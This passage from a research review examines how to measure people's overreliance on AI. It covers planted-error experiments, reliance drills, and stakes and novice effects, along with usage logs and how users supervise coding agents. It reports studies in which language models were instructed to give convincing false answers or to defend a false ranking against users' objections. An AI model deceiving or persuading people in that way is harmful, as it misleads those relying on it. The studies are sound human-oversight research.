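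Researchers can also instruct the model to make a mistake. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to give a false answer to a medical question and make its explanation as convincing as possible. The model attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition, although it typically answered correctly without the instruction. Errors like this match the model's usual style, but they may be more persuasive than its accidental ones.

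The safest approach is to collect the system's own errors and match them with correct answers of similar difficulty. Researchers could do this in four steps:

1. Run the system on a large set of cases with known answers. At a 2% error rate, 5,000 cases should produce about 100 errors.
2. Ask a separate group of people to answer the cases behind those errors, along with several hundred that the system got right, without seeing its output.
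3. Pair each error with a correct answer on the same topic, of about the same length, to a case that people found equally hard.
4. Show participants a mixture of the two.

Language models allow an even closer match between right and wrong answers, because the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Researchers can show the right answer to some participants and the wrong one to others. But this limits the study to questions the model answers inconsistently, and people may catch those errors more easily than the ones it makes every time.

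Step 1 takes a lot of work because someone has to verify thousands of answers. Records of ordinary use contain many cases but rarely show which answers were right. A collection of errors also goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. Planted errors take less work, and researchers can check how realistic they are by including some natural ones. If people accept 50% of the natural errors but only 30% of the planted ones, the planted ones are too easy to spot.

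### One error per person

Researchers can show each person a single wrong answer among many right ones instead of planting many errors. The estimate in the earlier example then needs 384 people. Everyone contributes to the result, and nobody becomes more watchful because of a previous error. Jones and colleagues used a similar approach when they counted how many people a chatbot misled in its final conversation.

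The wrong answer should appear at a random point after the first few cases, so that participants have some experience of the system but can't predict when it will fail. As in other studies with planted errors, some participants should see a correct answer to the same case and others should see no answer.

One error in 20 cases is still a 5% error rate. To match a system that is wrong 2% of the time, each person would have to judge 50 cases. At that error rate, the design needs 384 participants instead of the 960 needed when each person judges 20 cases, but the total is 19,200 judgments either way.

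The study also needs many different errors. If all 384 people see the same invented date, the study gives a precise estimate for that date but little information about other mistakes. Suppose the researchers instead use 48 errors and show each one to eight people. Decisions about the same error are likely to be similar, because some errors are more convincing than others. If the correlation between those decisions is 0.2, the 384 decisions contain only as much information about the system's errors in general as 160 independent ones.

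A single decision is also very little evidence about the person who made it, so this design can estimate how often people in general accept errors but can't identify who relies on the system too much.

### Showing more errors and correcting for it

Researchers can also collect natural errors, show participants far more of them than they would normally meet, and then reweight the results to match the real error rate. Suppose 30% of the answers in a study are wrong, and participants accept 30% of those wrong answers. They accept nine wrong answers for every 100 answers they see. In real use, where only 2% of answers are wrong, the same people would accept six per 1,000. To reweight the whole dataset, researchers count each wrong answer as one-fifteenth of a case (2% ÷ 30%) and each right answer as 1.4 cases (98% ÷ 70%).

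Reweighting corrects the mix of right and wrong answers but not the effect of that mix on participants' behaviour. If frequent errors made participants more watchful, the 30% acceptance rate is too low, and no weights can recover the true rate.

Signal detection theory offers a partial solution. It measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called d′, which is about 1.8 in this example. The researchers could give a second group the system at its normal 2% error rate. This group would see too few errors for the researchers to measure overreliance directly, but enough right answers to measure how often people accept them. Suppose the group accepts 98% of the right answers. If its members tell right from wrong as well as the first group but are more willing to accept answers, they should accept about 60% of the wrong ones. That is twice the first group's overreliance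 rate, and it means people accept about 12 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of six.

This calculation assumes that rarity affects only people's willingness to accept answers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes that as the classic view of the prevalence effect, but also cites studies in which people became worse at telling targets from other objects. If that happens with AI errors, even 60% is too low. A more direct check is to randomly assign people to error rates of, say, 5%, 10% and 30%, and see whether those who encounter rarer errors accept a larger share of them.

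### False threats at airports

Laboratory participants know they are in a study, so some organisations test people during their normal work. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, then tells the security officer whether she found it. These tests measure how well officers examine images, not how much they trust an AI, but they show how planted errors might work in practice.

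*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, officers at many airports who find too few of the projected threats have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

At one European airport, officers found 88% of the projected threats. This could overstate how many real threats they would find, because the projected ones don't always look real. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of the images, a sample that deliberately included extra images of threats that officers had missed. After correcting for this, the researchers found that about 34% of the images either contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items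 in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. An AI error inserted into a document could look out of place in the same way.

Planted targets can also improve the performance they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare targets, the letters T and O, and added trials that always contained one of them. In one experiment, the students found 74.4% of the ordinary targets with the extra trials and 68.7% without them. The improvement was mainly for the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. People were apparently learning what to look for rather than searching more carefully for everything.

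If the same is true of AI errors, a law firm that keeps planting false citations may teach its lawyers to check citations but not arguments. Its test results would improve while other kinds of error got through as often as before. The firm could test for this by occasionally planting a new kind of error.

The extra trials made up a quarter of the trials in the experiments with two letters, far more than an employer could plant in real work. Other evidence on their benefits is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which short bursts of common targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people examine each image.

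Test cases can also affect decisions outside the laboratory. Epping and colleagues ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. People received feedback on some images, which had known answers, while the rest were images the platform needed labelled. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of this second group. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the second group. An employer who plants errors therefore can't assume that staff would behave the same way without the planted errors.

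### Reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues propose similar tests, called reliance drills, for people who use AI at work. An organisation secretly adds mistakes to the AI's output and records whether users reject them. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to staff to see who clicks.

In the main example, doctors use an AI to draft replies to patients. The AI deliberately includes a small but important medical error in about one email in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send that email, the system blocks it and tells her about the mistake. This makes the drill safer than planting an error in a patient's records, because the patient never receives the wrong advice.

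At this rate, drills could measure overreliance across a large organisation but not in one person. A doctor who sends 20 of these emails a day would face a drill about every 50 working days, or about four times a year. If she accepts half of all errors, she still has a 6% chance of passing all four drills. A careful colleague who accepts only 10% of errors has a 34% chance of failing at least one, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone for a single failure. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same doctor, a hospital would need about 150 such doctors to estimate the overall rate of accepted errors to within five percentage points in a year.

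Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following the AI on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A failed drill doesn't necessarily show this, because the drill doesn't measure how the person performs without the AI. A tired doctor might have written the same mistake herself.

Hunter and colleagues warn that a planted error could cause harm if nobody stops it in time, especially in an emergency. They suggest letting doctors suspend the drills, and they would never run them in live nuclear command systems. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor, or start rejecting good advice. Employers should therefore also track how often staff reject correct answers, which is easy because an accurate system produces so many.

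Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial to test whether drills reduce overreliance. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions alone, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. A trial of 150 students is probably too small. Suppose each group has 50 students, the AI makes natural mistakes on 10% of 75 questions, and the correlation among each student's responses to those mistakes is 0.2. The trial would then have less than a 50% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%. With about 120 students in each group, the chance would be roughly 80%.

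## How far do laboratory results carry over to everyday use?

Most participants in research on trust in AI are not doing their ordinary jobs, unlike security officers who search for projected weapons. Participants usually know little about the task, often work with a simulated AI, and lose little or nothing if they are wrong. Each of these differences could make them seem to trust an AI more, or less, than they would in everyday life.

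A difference of this kind can distort a rate, such as the share of wrong answers that people accept, or a comparison, such as whether explanations reduce that share. Comparisons are often more reliable, because anything that affects both groups equally cancels out.

### Small payments and imagined consequences

The definition of trust that researchers cite most often requires people to have something to lose. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that many experiments leave this out. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and 12 studies gave participants nothing to lose. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 48 used imaginary consequences, such as lost game points or a simulated car crash. Only 20 used real ones, and only four of those let participants lose money as well as earn it. Vereschak and colleagues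 argue that without vulnerability, researchers are studying confidence instead of trust.

Low stakes also give participants little reason to check the AI's answers. In the hotel review experiment, participants earned 12 cents for each right answer. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a participant could catch half of its errors by spending an extra 30 seconds on each answer. Checking would raise her chance of being right by five percentage points, which is worth 0.6 cents, or 72 cents an hour. She would do better to accept the advice and move on, whereas a lawyer filing a court brief would have good reason to check. We therefore expect laboratory studies to overstate overreliance in settings where mistakes have serious consequences.

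Telling participants to imagine a serious decision may not help much. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) warns that their main motive can become payment rather than the perceived importance of the decision.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of payment directly. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model that was nearly always wrong on these questions. In three of the experiments, a random half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows how often people with access to the AI were right.

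| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Right without payment | Right with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | On request | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | On request, with reminders of the payment | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | Automatically, with reminders of the payment | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people ask for advice less often in Studies 2 and 3. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so payment must have made them reject more of it. But in Study 2, people who had access to the AI and stood to lose money still declined only 2% of the questions, even though they would have earned more on average by declining them all.

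Johnson's experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) had the opposite result. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild, while the other could earn £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explains that researchers generally assume that money increases effort and that effort can improve performance. The higher-stakes group did spend longer on each diagnosis, but it overrelied on the AI more.

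Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure. However, the higher-stakes group also had a harder target, because it needed 90% accuracy to keep its full bonus, compared with 75% for the other group. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5, so it is unclear whether the higher-stakes group cared more. The film experiments are better evidence because they were much larger and payment raised accuracy in all three. They suggest that low stakes exaggerate overreliance somewhat.

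Researchers can't reproduce the stakes of a court case or a cancer diagnosis, but they can randomly assign people to several levels of payment. If overreliance keeps falling as the payment rises, unpaid studies probably overestimate how much people overrely on AI in important decisions.

### Novices in place of professionals

Novices took part in 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Novices are cheap and easy to recruit online, but they often lack the knowledge to notice an AI's mistakes. In the experiments on medical images, inexperienced readers were more easily misled than experienced ones, so results from novices could exaggerate how much professionals overrely on AI.

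Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared the two groups by asking 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to judge whether messages praising a student were effective. GPT-4, an older language model, had labelled each message, and the researchers selected the cases so that 80% of its labels were right. The table shows the results without AI and with the labels alone, though participants also used versions with explanations.

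| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without AI, on cases the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong with AI labels, on cases the AI got wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Right without AI, on all cases | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right with AI labels, on all cases | 70.3% | 74.2% |

With labels, the online workers' overreliance rate was 9.5 percentage points higher than the tutors' (95% confidence interval about 1 to 18 points, calculated from the group averages and standard deviations). Both groups got more than half of these cases wrong without help, so the wrong labels added only about 22 points to the online workers' error rate and 14 to the tutors'.

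Professional skill probably doesn't explain the difference, because the tutors were no better than the online workers at judging messages without the AI. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22, compared with 39 for the online workers.

The paper's figures imply that the tutors also rejected more of the right labels, about 21% compared with 13%. d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, is about 0.4 for both groups when calculated from these averages. The tutors seem to have been less willing to follow the AI, but no better at spotting its errors. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every label.

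Studies of novices may therefore overestimate how much professionals overrely on AI and underestimate how much they underrely on it. Researchers who can't recruit hundreds of professionals could give the same cases to a large group of novices and a smaller group of professionals and compare the results. They should first check that the professionals do better than the novices when neither group uses AI, since a job title doesn't guarantee skill at the experimental task.

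Professionals also often make decisions together, but 81 of the 83 papers in the survey by Vereschak and colleagues studied individuals. In a group, a colleague might spot an error that one person would miss, or everyone might assume that someone else has checked.

### Advice without a real AI

Seven of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used simulated AI, which can leave out much of what happens when someone uses a real system.

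Simulated answers may be an adequate substitute for a live model when the task is a single factual question. Marcoccia and colleagues first let participants consult a live language model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests, and then repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance. Access to the live model reduced the share of questions that participants declined to answer from 36% to 6%, and access to the prepared answers reduced it from 44% to 3%.

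Conversations are harder to simulate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources of information. The models are now old, but results with newer ones still depend on what users tell them and how users interpret the replies.

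An experiment that only displayed the right diagnosis would not have revealed this problem. Experiments with prepared advice probably overestimate how much correct information people get from a chatbot, and therefore how much it helps them. To measure the difference, researchers could have some participants talk to the real system, then show the advice they receive to others as a finished answer.

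Researchers can also use a real AI on artificial cases. Johnson trained an image-recognition model to diagnose the computer-generated creatures. It was 90% accurate on images like those in its training data and 69% accurate on more varied ones. Participants therefore saw mistakes the AI actually made, and no patient was at risk.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Some researchers study an AI's explanations by asking people to predict what the AI will decide. This is called a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the AI is supposed to help with. It forces people to pay attention to the AI, whereas someone making a real decision can ignore its explanation.

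*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of task using the same 24 photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people learned how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether the AI would put it above a certain percentage. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had advice with explanations. The explanations showed similar meals for half the photographs and listed the ingredients the AI had recognised for the other half.

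| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making the decision (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who did the proxy task of predicting the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar meals. People who made the decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, but they also made more mistakes with those explanations. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have misjudged which version users would trust, and one who relied on trust ratings from the decision task would have chosen the version that led to more mistakes.

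The differences in trust were small, and the two experiments had separate participants and different rates of pay. But repeats of both experiments gave the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Since the order reversed, researchers can't correct for a proxy task by adding or subtracting a few points. They need to test people on the decision itself and let them choose how much attention to give the AI.

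Judging photographs of food for a small payment is very different from planning a diet. The choice of questions also affects the results. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot that was always wrong persuaded many more people on questions they felt unsure about. To measure a realistic rate of overreliance, researchers should sample questions that people actually ask an AI.

### Answering first and seeing unrequested advice

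In the judge-advisor design, participants give an answer before they see the advice. Vereschak and colleagues point out that this order is rare in real life. They found seven papers that tested working prototypes, and in those the advice appeared immediately.

If answering before seeing the AI's recommendation makes people think harder or cling to their answers, they will follow the AI less often, so experiments that require this probably understate overreliance and may overstate underreliance. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to answer first. Researchers can measure the effect by randomly assigning half of the participants to answer first and comparing the two groups' final answers on the same cases.

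Other questions during an experiment can have similar effects. In Study 2 of the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people how confident they were after each answer. Unpaid participants who had no AI declined to answer 17% of the questions, compared with 32% in Study 3, which left out the confidence ratings. The researchers suspected that the ratings had encouraged guessing. The two studies had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

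Most experiments also show everyone the AI's advice, which exaggerates the effect of systems that people have to choose to consult. In the trial with doctors in Pakistan, for example, the 14-point effect of the errors is an average that includes the roughly 30% of doctors who, according to NEJM Clinician, didn't consult ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on those doctors, the effect on the rest was about 20 points (14 ÷ 0.7). The 14-point figure is the relevant one for a hospital where doctors are free to ignore the AI, while a hospital that displays advice on every patient's record would probably see an effect closer to 20 points.

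Whether people requested the advice made little difference for the film questions. With no money at stake, they declined to answer 2% of the questions when they could ask for advice and 1% when it appeared automatically. But this comparison is again between separate studies, and people who had to ask for advice did so for 88% of the questions. Automatic advice should matter more where people rarely ask. It is also increasingly realistic, since search engines now display unrequested AI summaries.

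Experiments can also give people an unusually good first impression of the AI. Chen and colleagues made its first five labels correct, and Johnson did the same with the first six diagnoses. This prevents an early error from affecting the whole session. But since trust holds up better after a good start, these studies may overstate how much people rely on a system that makes a mistake on the first day. Researchers could measure any overstatement by varying when the first error occurs.

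Experiments also often give feedback sooner than people would get it outside the laboratory. In the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 39 studies gave feedback immediately, and only two made participants wait a day or longer. A doctor may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right. Jones and colleagues found that a chatbot's record mattered much more when people learned the correct answers, so experiments with instant feedback probably exaggerate how closely trust follows accuracy in everyday use.

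### Telling people that the AI may be wrong

A general warning that the AI can make mistakes makes planted errors less deceptive. But if the warning made participants much more careful, the experiment would understate overreliance among ordinary users who overlook such notices.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning in a randomized trial with 186 medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each, then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

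The trial is weaker evidence that warnings fail than the paper's title suggests. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have reduced the rate of changes to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. The students were reluctant to take the advice even without a warning, which left little room for a warning to make them more cautious. The researchers also designed every case so that both diagnoses were plausible, so the trial can't show whether a warning helps people tell right advice from wrong.

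The students followed the AI much less than people in many other experiments did. They had medical training, had already committed to an answer, and saw only advice that contradicted them. The same warning might have a larger effect on people who would otherwise accept the first answer they see.

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed other evidence and found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a permanent disclaimer and two other interventions each reduced overreliance in some versions of the task but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it, but not the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail seem more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, they helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

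A general warning probably won't change an experiment's results much. Researchers should be more careful about telling participants which kinds of answer are likely to be wrong, because that could give participants help that ordinary users don't get.

### Suspicion, guesswork and secret AI use

An experiment can go wrong if participants don't believe what the researchers tell them. Vereschak and colleagues mention a simulated emergency evacuation that participants rated only 1.5 out of 7 for credibility. People who think an emergency is fake may follow a machine they would not trust in a real one, or ignore it because the outcome doesn't matter. Participants may also doubt what they are told about the adviser. Many in Maier and colleagues' experiment did not believe that their human partner was human.

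Deception in one study may also create suspicion in the next. Johnson told participants that they could lose some or all of their bonus, but paid everyone the full £4.50 and explained this afterwards. That was fair to the participants, but some might not believe a later researcher who tells them they could lose money.

Participants may also guess what the researchers are testing. Someone who fills in a questionnaire about trust and then gets a strange answer from the AI may start looking for planted errors, and the study would then underestimate overreliance. Another participant may follow the AI because she thinks the researchers want her to. Guessing is easier when a study compares two versions of a system and every participant sees both.

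Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving questions about trust until after the decisions. At the end, before explaining the study's purpose, they can ask participants what they thought it was. Removing everyone who guessed correctly is risky, however. If a warning leads more people to guess correctly, the people left in the warned group would differ from those left in the comparison group. The main analysis should include everyone, with a separate analysis of those who didn't guess correctly.

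Participants who secretly use another AI cause a different problem, especially in online studies, where they can paste a question into a chatbot. Suppose people accept 60% of planted errors when they have no outside help, but a fifth of participants ask another chatbot, which catches every error. The measured overreliance rate will be 48% instead of 60%.

If people in the unaided group secretly use AI, they can distort different results in opposite directions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer language models often answered most of their film questions correctly, so a participant who secretly used one would probably have answered more questions and got more of them right. The experiment would then understate the effect of AI on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but overstate how much the study's own AI reduced accuracy.

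Secret chatbot use can also undermine questionnaires. If a participant lets a chatbot fill in a trust scale, the answers can look consistent but reveal nothing about her own attitude.

Researchers can record when participants paste text or leave the page, though this won't detect someone using a phone. They can also ask participants whether they used AI, after promising that the answer won't affect payment. A stronger check is to repeat the experiment with a smaller group in a supervised room. If unaided accuracy is much lower there than among similar people online, secret AI use is one likely reason.

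### Do the findings go out of date?

A figure for how often an AI misleads people can become outdated as soon as developers release a better model. Marcoccia and colleagues used Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost all of their film questions wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often answered the others correctly. Access to one of those models might have raised people's accuracy instead of lowering it.

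The finding that people rarely say "I don't know" when they can ask an AI may hold for longer, because it depends less on whether the AI's answers are right. It could still change with users' experience, since they may become more careful after often catching a chatbot inventing facts, or check answers less after years of using accurate systems.

An old experiment and a new one may give different results because the models have changed, the users have changed, or both. Researchers can separate these effects if they keep the original AI answers and show them to half of a new group of participants, while the other half sees a current model's answers to the same questions. A difference between the halves would come from the models. If people who see the original answers behave differently from the original participants, the users have probably changed, provided that the researchers recruited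 both groups in the same way.

### Why use a laboratory at all?

Observing people who use AI in their own work could avoid many of these problems, but those people choose when to use it. Suppose insurance staff make mistakes on 20% of difficult claims and 5% of easy ones, with or without AI, and consult the AI only about the difficult ones. The company's records will show an error rate four times as high on claims where staff used the AI, even though the AI had no effect. Researchers would avoid this problem by randomly choosing which claims come with AI advice.

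Experiments can also isolate causes that are hard to observe otherwise. Marcoccia and colleagues write that they aimed to isolate the effect of having an answer available when it is systematically unreliable, not to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. Researchers can't measure this effect from ordinary records of chatbot use, because those records don't include the questions people would have declined to answer without a chatbot.

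The experiment shows what caused the change in behaviour, but not that the behaviour was irrational. The researchers also argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know this when they began. Someone whose chatbot normally gives her good answers about films could reasonably expect it to know these details too.

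This defence of laboratory work is strongest when a comparison gives the same result in different settings. If online workers accept ten percentage points more wrong answers than professionals, whichever version of a system they use, the difference between the versions will be the same for both groups. In the experiments with photographs of meals, however, a change of task reversed which explanations people trusted more.

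Researchers can test whether a comparison holds by repeating it with one feature made more realistic, for example by having participants make real decisions instead of predictions. But measuring how much an effect differs between two settings takes about four times as many participants as measuring the effect with the same precision. For researchers who can run only one such test, the task is a good feature to vary, since changing it can reverse a result as well as make it larger or smaller.

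## What can be learned from people using AI in their own work and lives?

Researchers can also study people who use AI for their own purposes, with real consequences. These studies are more realistic than laboratory experiments, but researchers have less control.

### What usage logs record

A usage log is a software record of what people do with a product. Depending on the product, researchers may see in the log whether someone accepted an AI's answer, how much they edited it, whether they copied it or opened its sources, and whether they interrupted an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands).

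Logs can cover far more people than an experiment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

None of the behaviours in a log is trust by itself, because each has other possible causes.

| Behaviour in the log | Explanations other than trust or distrust |
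|---|---|
| Accepting an answer | The answer was right, or the user was in a hurry or didn't care |
| Making few edits | The draft was good, or the user never did anything with it |
| Copying text | The user wanted to check it somewhere else |
| Not opening sources | The user already knew the answer |
| Interrupting an agent | The user changed her mind or forgot to mention something |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring reliance on written output by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the AI's draft into the final version. This works for any text, but it treats all changes alike. If the draft's only error is a date given as 2019 instead of 2018, a user can correct it by changing one character. A user who rewords every sentence but keeps the date will produce a very high edit distance, despite having relied on the AI where it was wrong.

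To learn whether people accept the right answers, researchers need to check some of the answers. They could randomly sample 500 answers that users accepted and 500 that they rejected, and have experts mark them without knowing which ones were accepted. If 4% of the accepted answers and 20% of the rejected ones are wrong, users can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. If the figures are 4% and 5%, users are probably rejecting answers for other reasons, such as style.

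### Signs of overreliance on a screen

Checking answers by hand is slow, so it would help to be able to detect overreliance from logs of user behavior. Liu and colleagues looked for signs of it in the experiment that gave 77 people a chatbot with planted misinformation. The experiment combined features of field and laboratory studies. Participants worked on their own computers while a browser extension recorded their scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, but the researchers chose the tasks and knew where the errors were.

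Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that appeared in a participant's final answer. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot. They then used machine learning to group similar stretches of activity, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and found five behaviours associated with high or low overreliance.

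| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without edits | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task at the start | Article, trip | Not found | Scrolled through the task page, with pauses |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
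| Finding and editing text | Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small changes in specific places |
| Hesitating before a question | Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Not found |

The last behaviour suggests that asking follow-up questions may not be a sign of careful checking. One participant reported explaining why they disagreed, and said that the chatbot "convinced me". But only nine people showed this pattern, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its false ranking. People who question a chatbot that admits its mistakes might rely on it less.

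The link between copying and overreliance also comes partly from how overreliance was measured. If a paragraph contains a planted error, anyone who pastes it without editing keeps the error. Someone who pasted accurate paragraphs just as quickly would leave the same log, but would have saved time without keeping any errors. The study can't separate these cases because everyone's chatbot had planted errors. Researchers could give half of the participants an accurate chatbot and see whether people copy less from the faulty one.

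None of the five behaviours appeared in all three tasks, so an employer could not simply use them to detect overreliance in other work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-minute time limit, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviours, and that they had too little data to predict who would overrely.

### Do experienced users supervise agents less?

Agents create a new kind of log, because people can supervise them while they work. In early 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before actions such as running a command, but users could approve everything automatically. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a February 2026 analysis by Anthropic found that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with roughly 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40%.

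Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so the previous finding may not simply reflect growing trust or carelessness. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, gives the rate as 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message) for people with around 10 sessions and around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

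That is plausible, but the averages could change for other reasons:

- Experienced users may give the agent longer tasks. If their turns last two minutes instead of one, interrupting 9% of turns means 4.5 interruptions per 100 minutes of work, slightly fewer than the 5 of a new user.
- People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group contains fewer sceptics.
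- Someone's 750th session takes place later than her tenth, often with a better model.
- New users may not yet have found the setting for automatic approval.

Researchers could deal with the second problem by following the same people over time, and with the third by comparing new and experienced users of the same model in the same week.

Even then, researchers would not know whether people had become more trusting or better at judging when to intervene, because an interruption rate, like an agreement rate, doesn't show whether people picked the right moments. Researchers also need to know which turns were going wrong, perhaps from tests of the finished code.

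Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This figure alone doesn't show that anyone is careless, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, which could not have run even if approved.

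The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, proposes the same pattern as a hypothesis for future research. However, testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. Randomly assigning each tester a point at which the dangerous command appears, and comparing testers by their assigned point, would rule this out.

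The testers also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who could lose her own files. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so independent researchers should repeat the test. Still, the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious, and about six in seven testers approved them. If the rate in ordinary work is close to that, experienced users who stop approving commands one by one lose less protection than it seems.

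Approval logs also leave out much of what supervisors do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin supervising while they configure the agent and plan the task. Anthropic's figures fit this, since users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. However, users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the gap doesn't measure how carefully people check each.

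*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that when developers find a mistake, some tell the agent how to correct it, while others fix it themselves because that is quicker. A researcher who counted only refused requests would miss both kinds of correction. The evidence so far shows that experienced users supervise agents differently, but it does not show that they trust agents more or judge them better.

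Fatigue is another possibility. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervision demanding even when the agent reduced their workload. The paper suggests that this leads them to approve code they don't fully understand, but it also notes that supervision may be demanding because they don't understand the code.

### Personal advice, two weeks later

Logs usually end when the user closes the program, so they don't show whether someone acted on the AI's advice. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked what people did in their daily lives after talking to an AI. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to nine groups and had them talk with GPT-4o, an older model, for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or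 relationships, and the ninth, a control group, discussed hobbies or interests.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned for a second session. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

The researchers knew this only from what participants told them. The paper acknowledges that participants may have misremembered, or wanted to give the answer they thought the researchers expected. It is also unclear what counts as following advice. For example, someone the AI told to sleep more might say they had followed the advice after going to bed early once.

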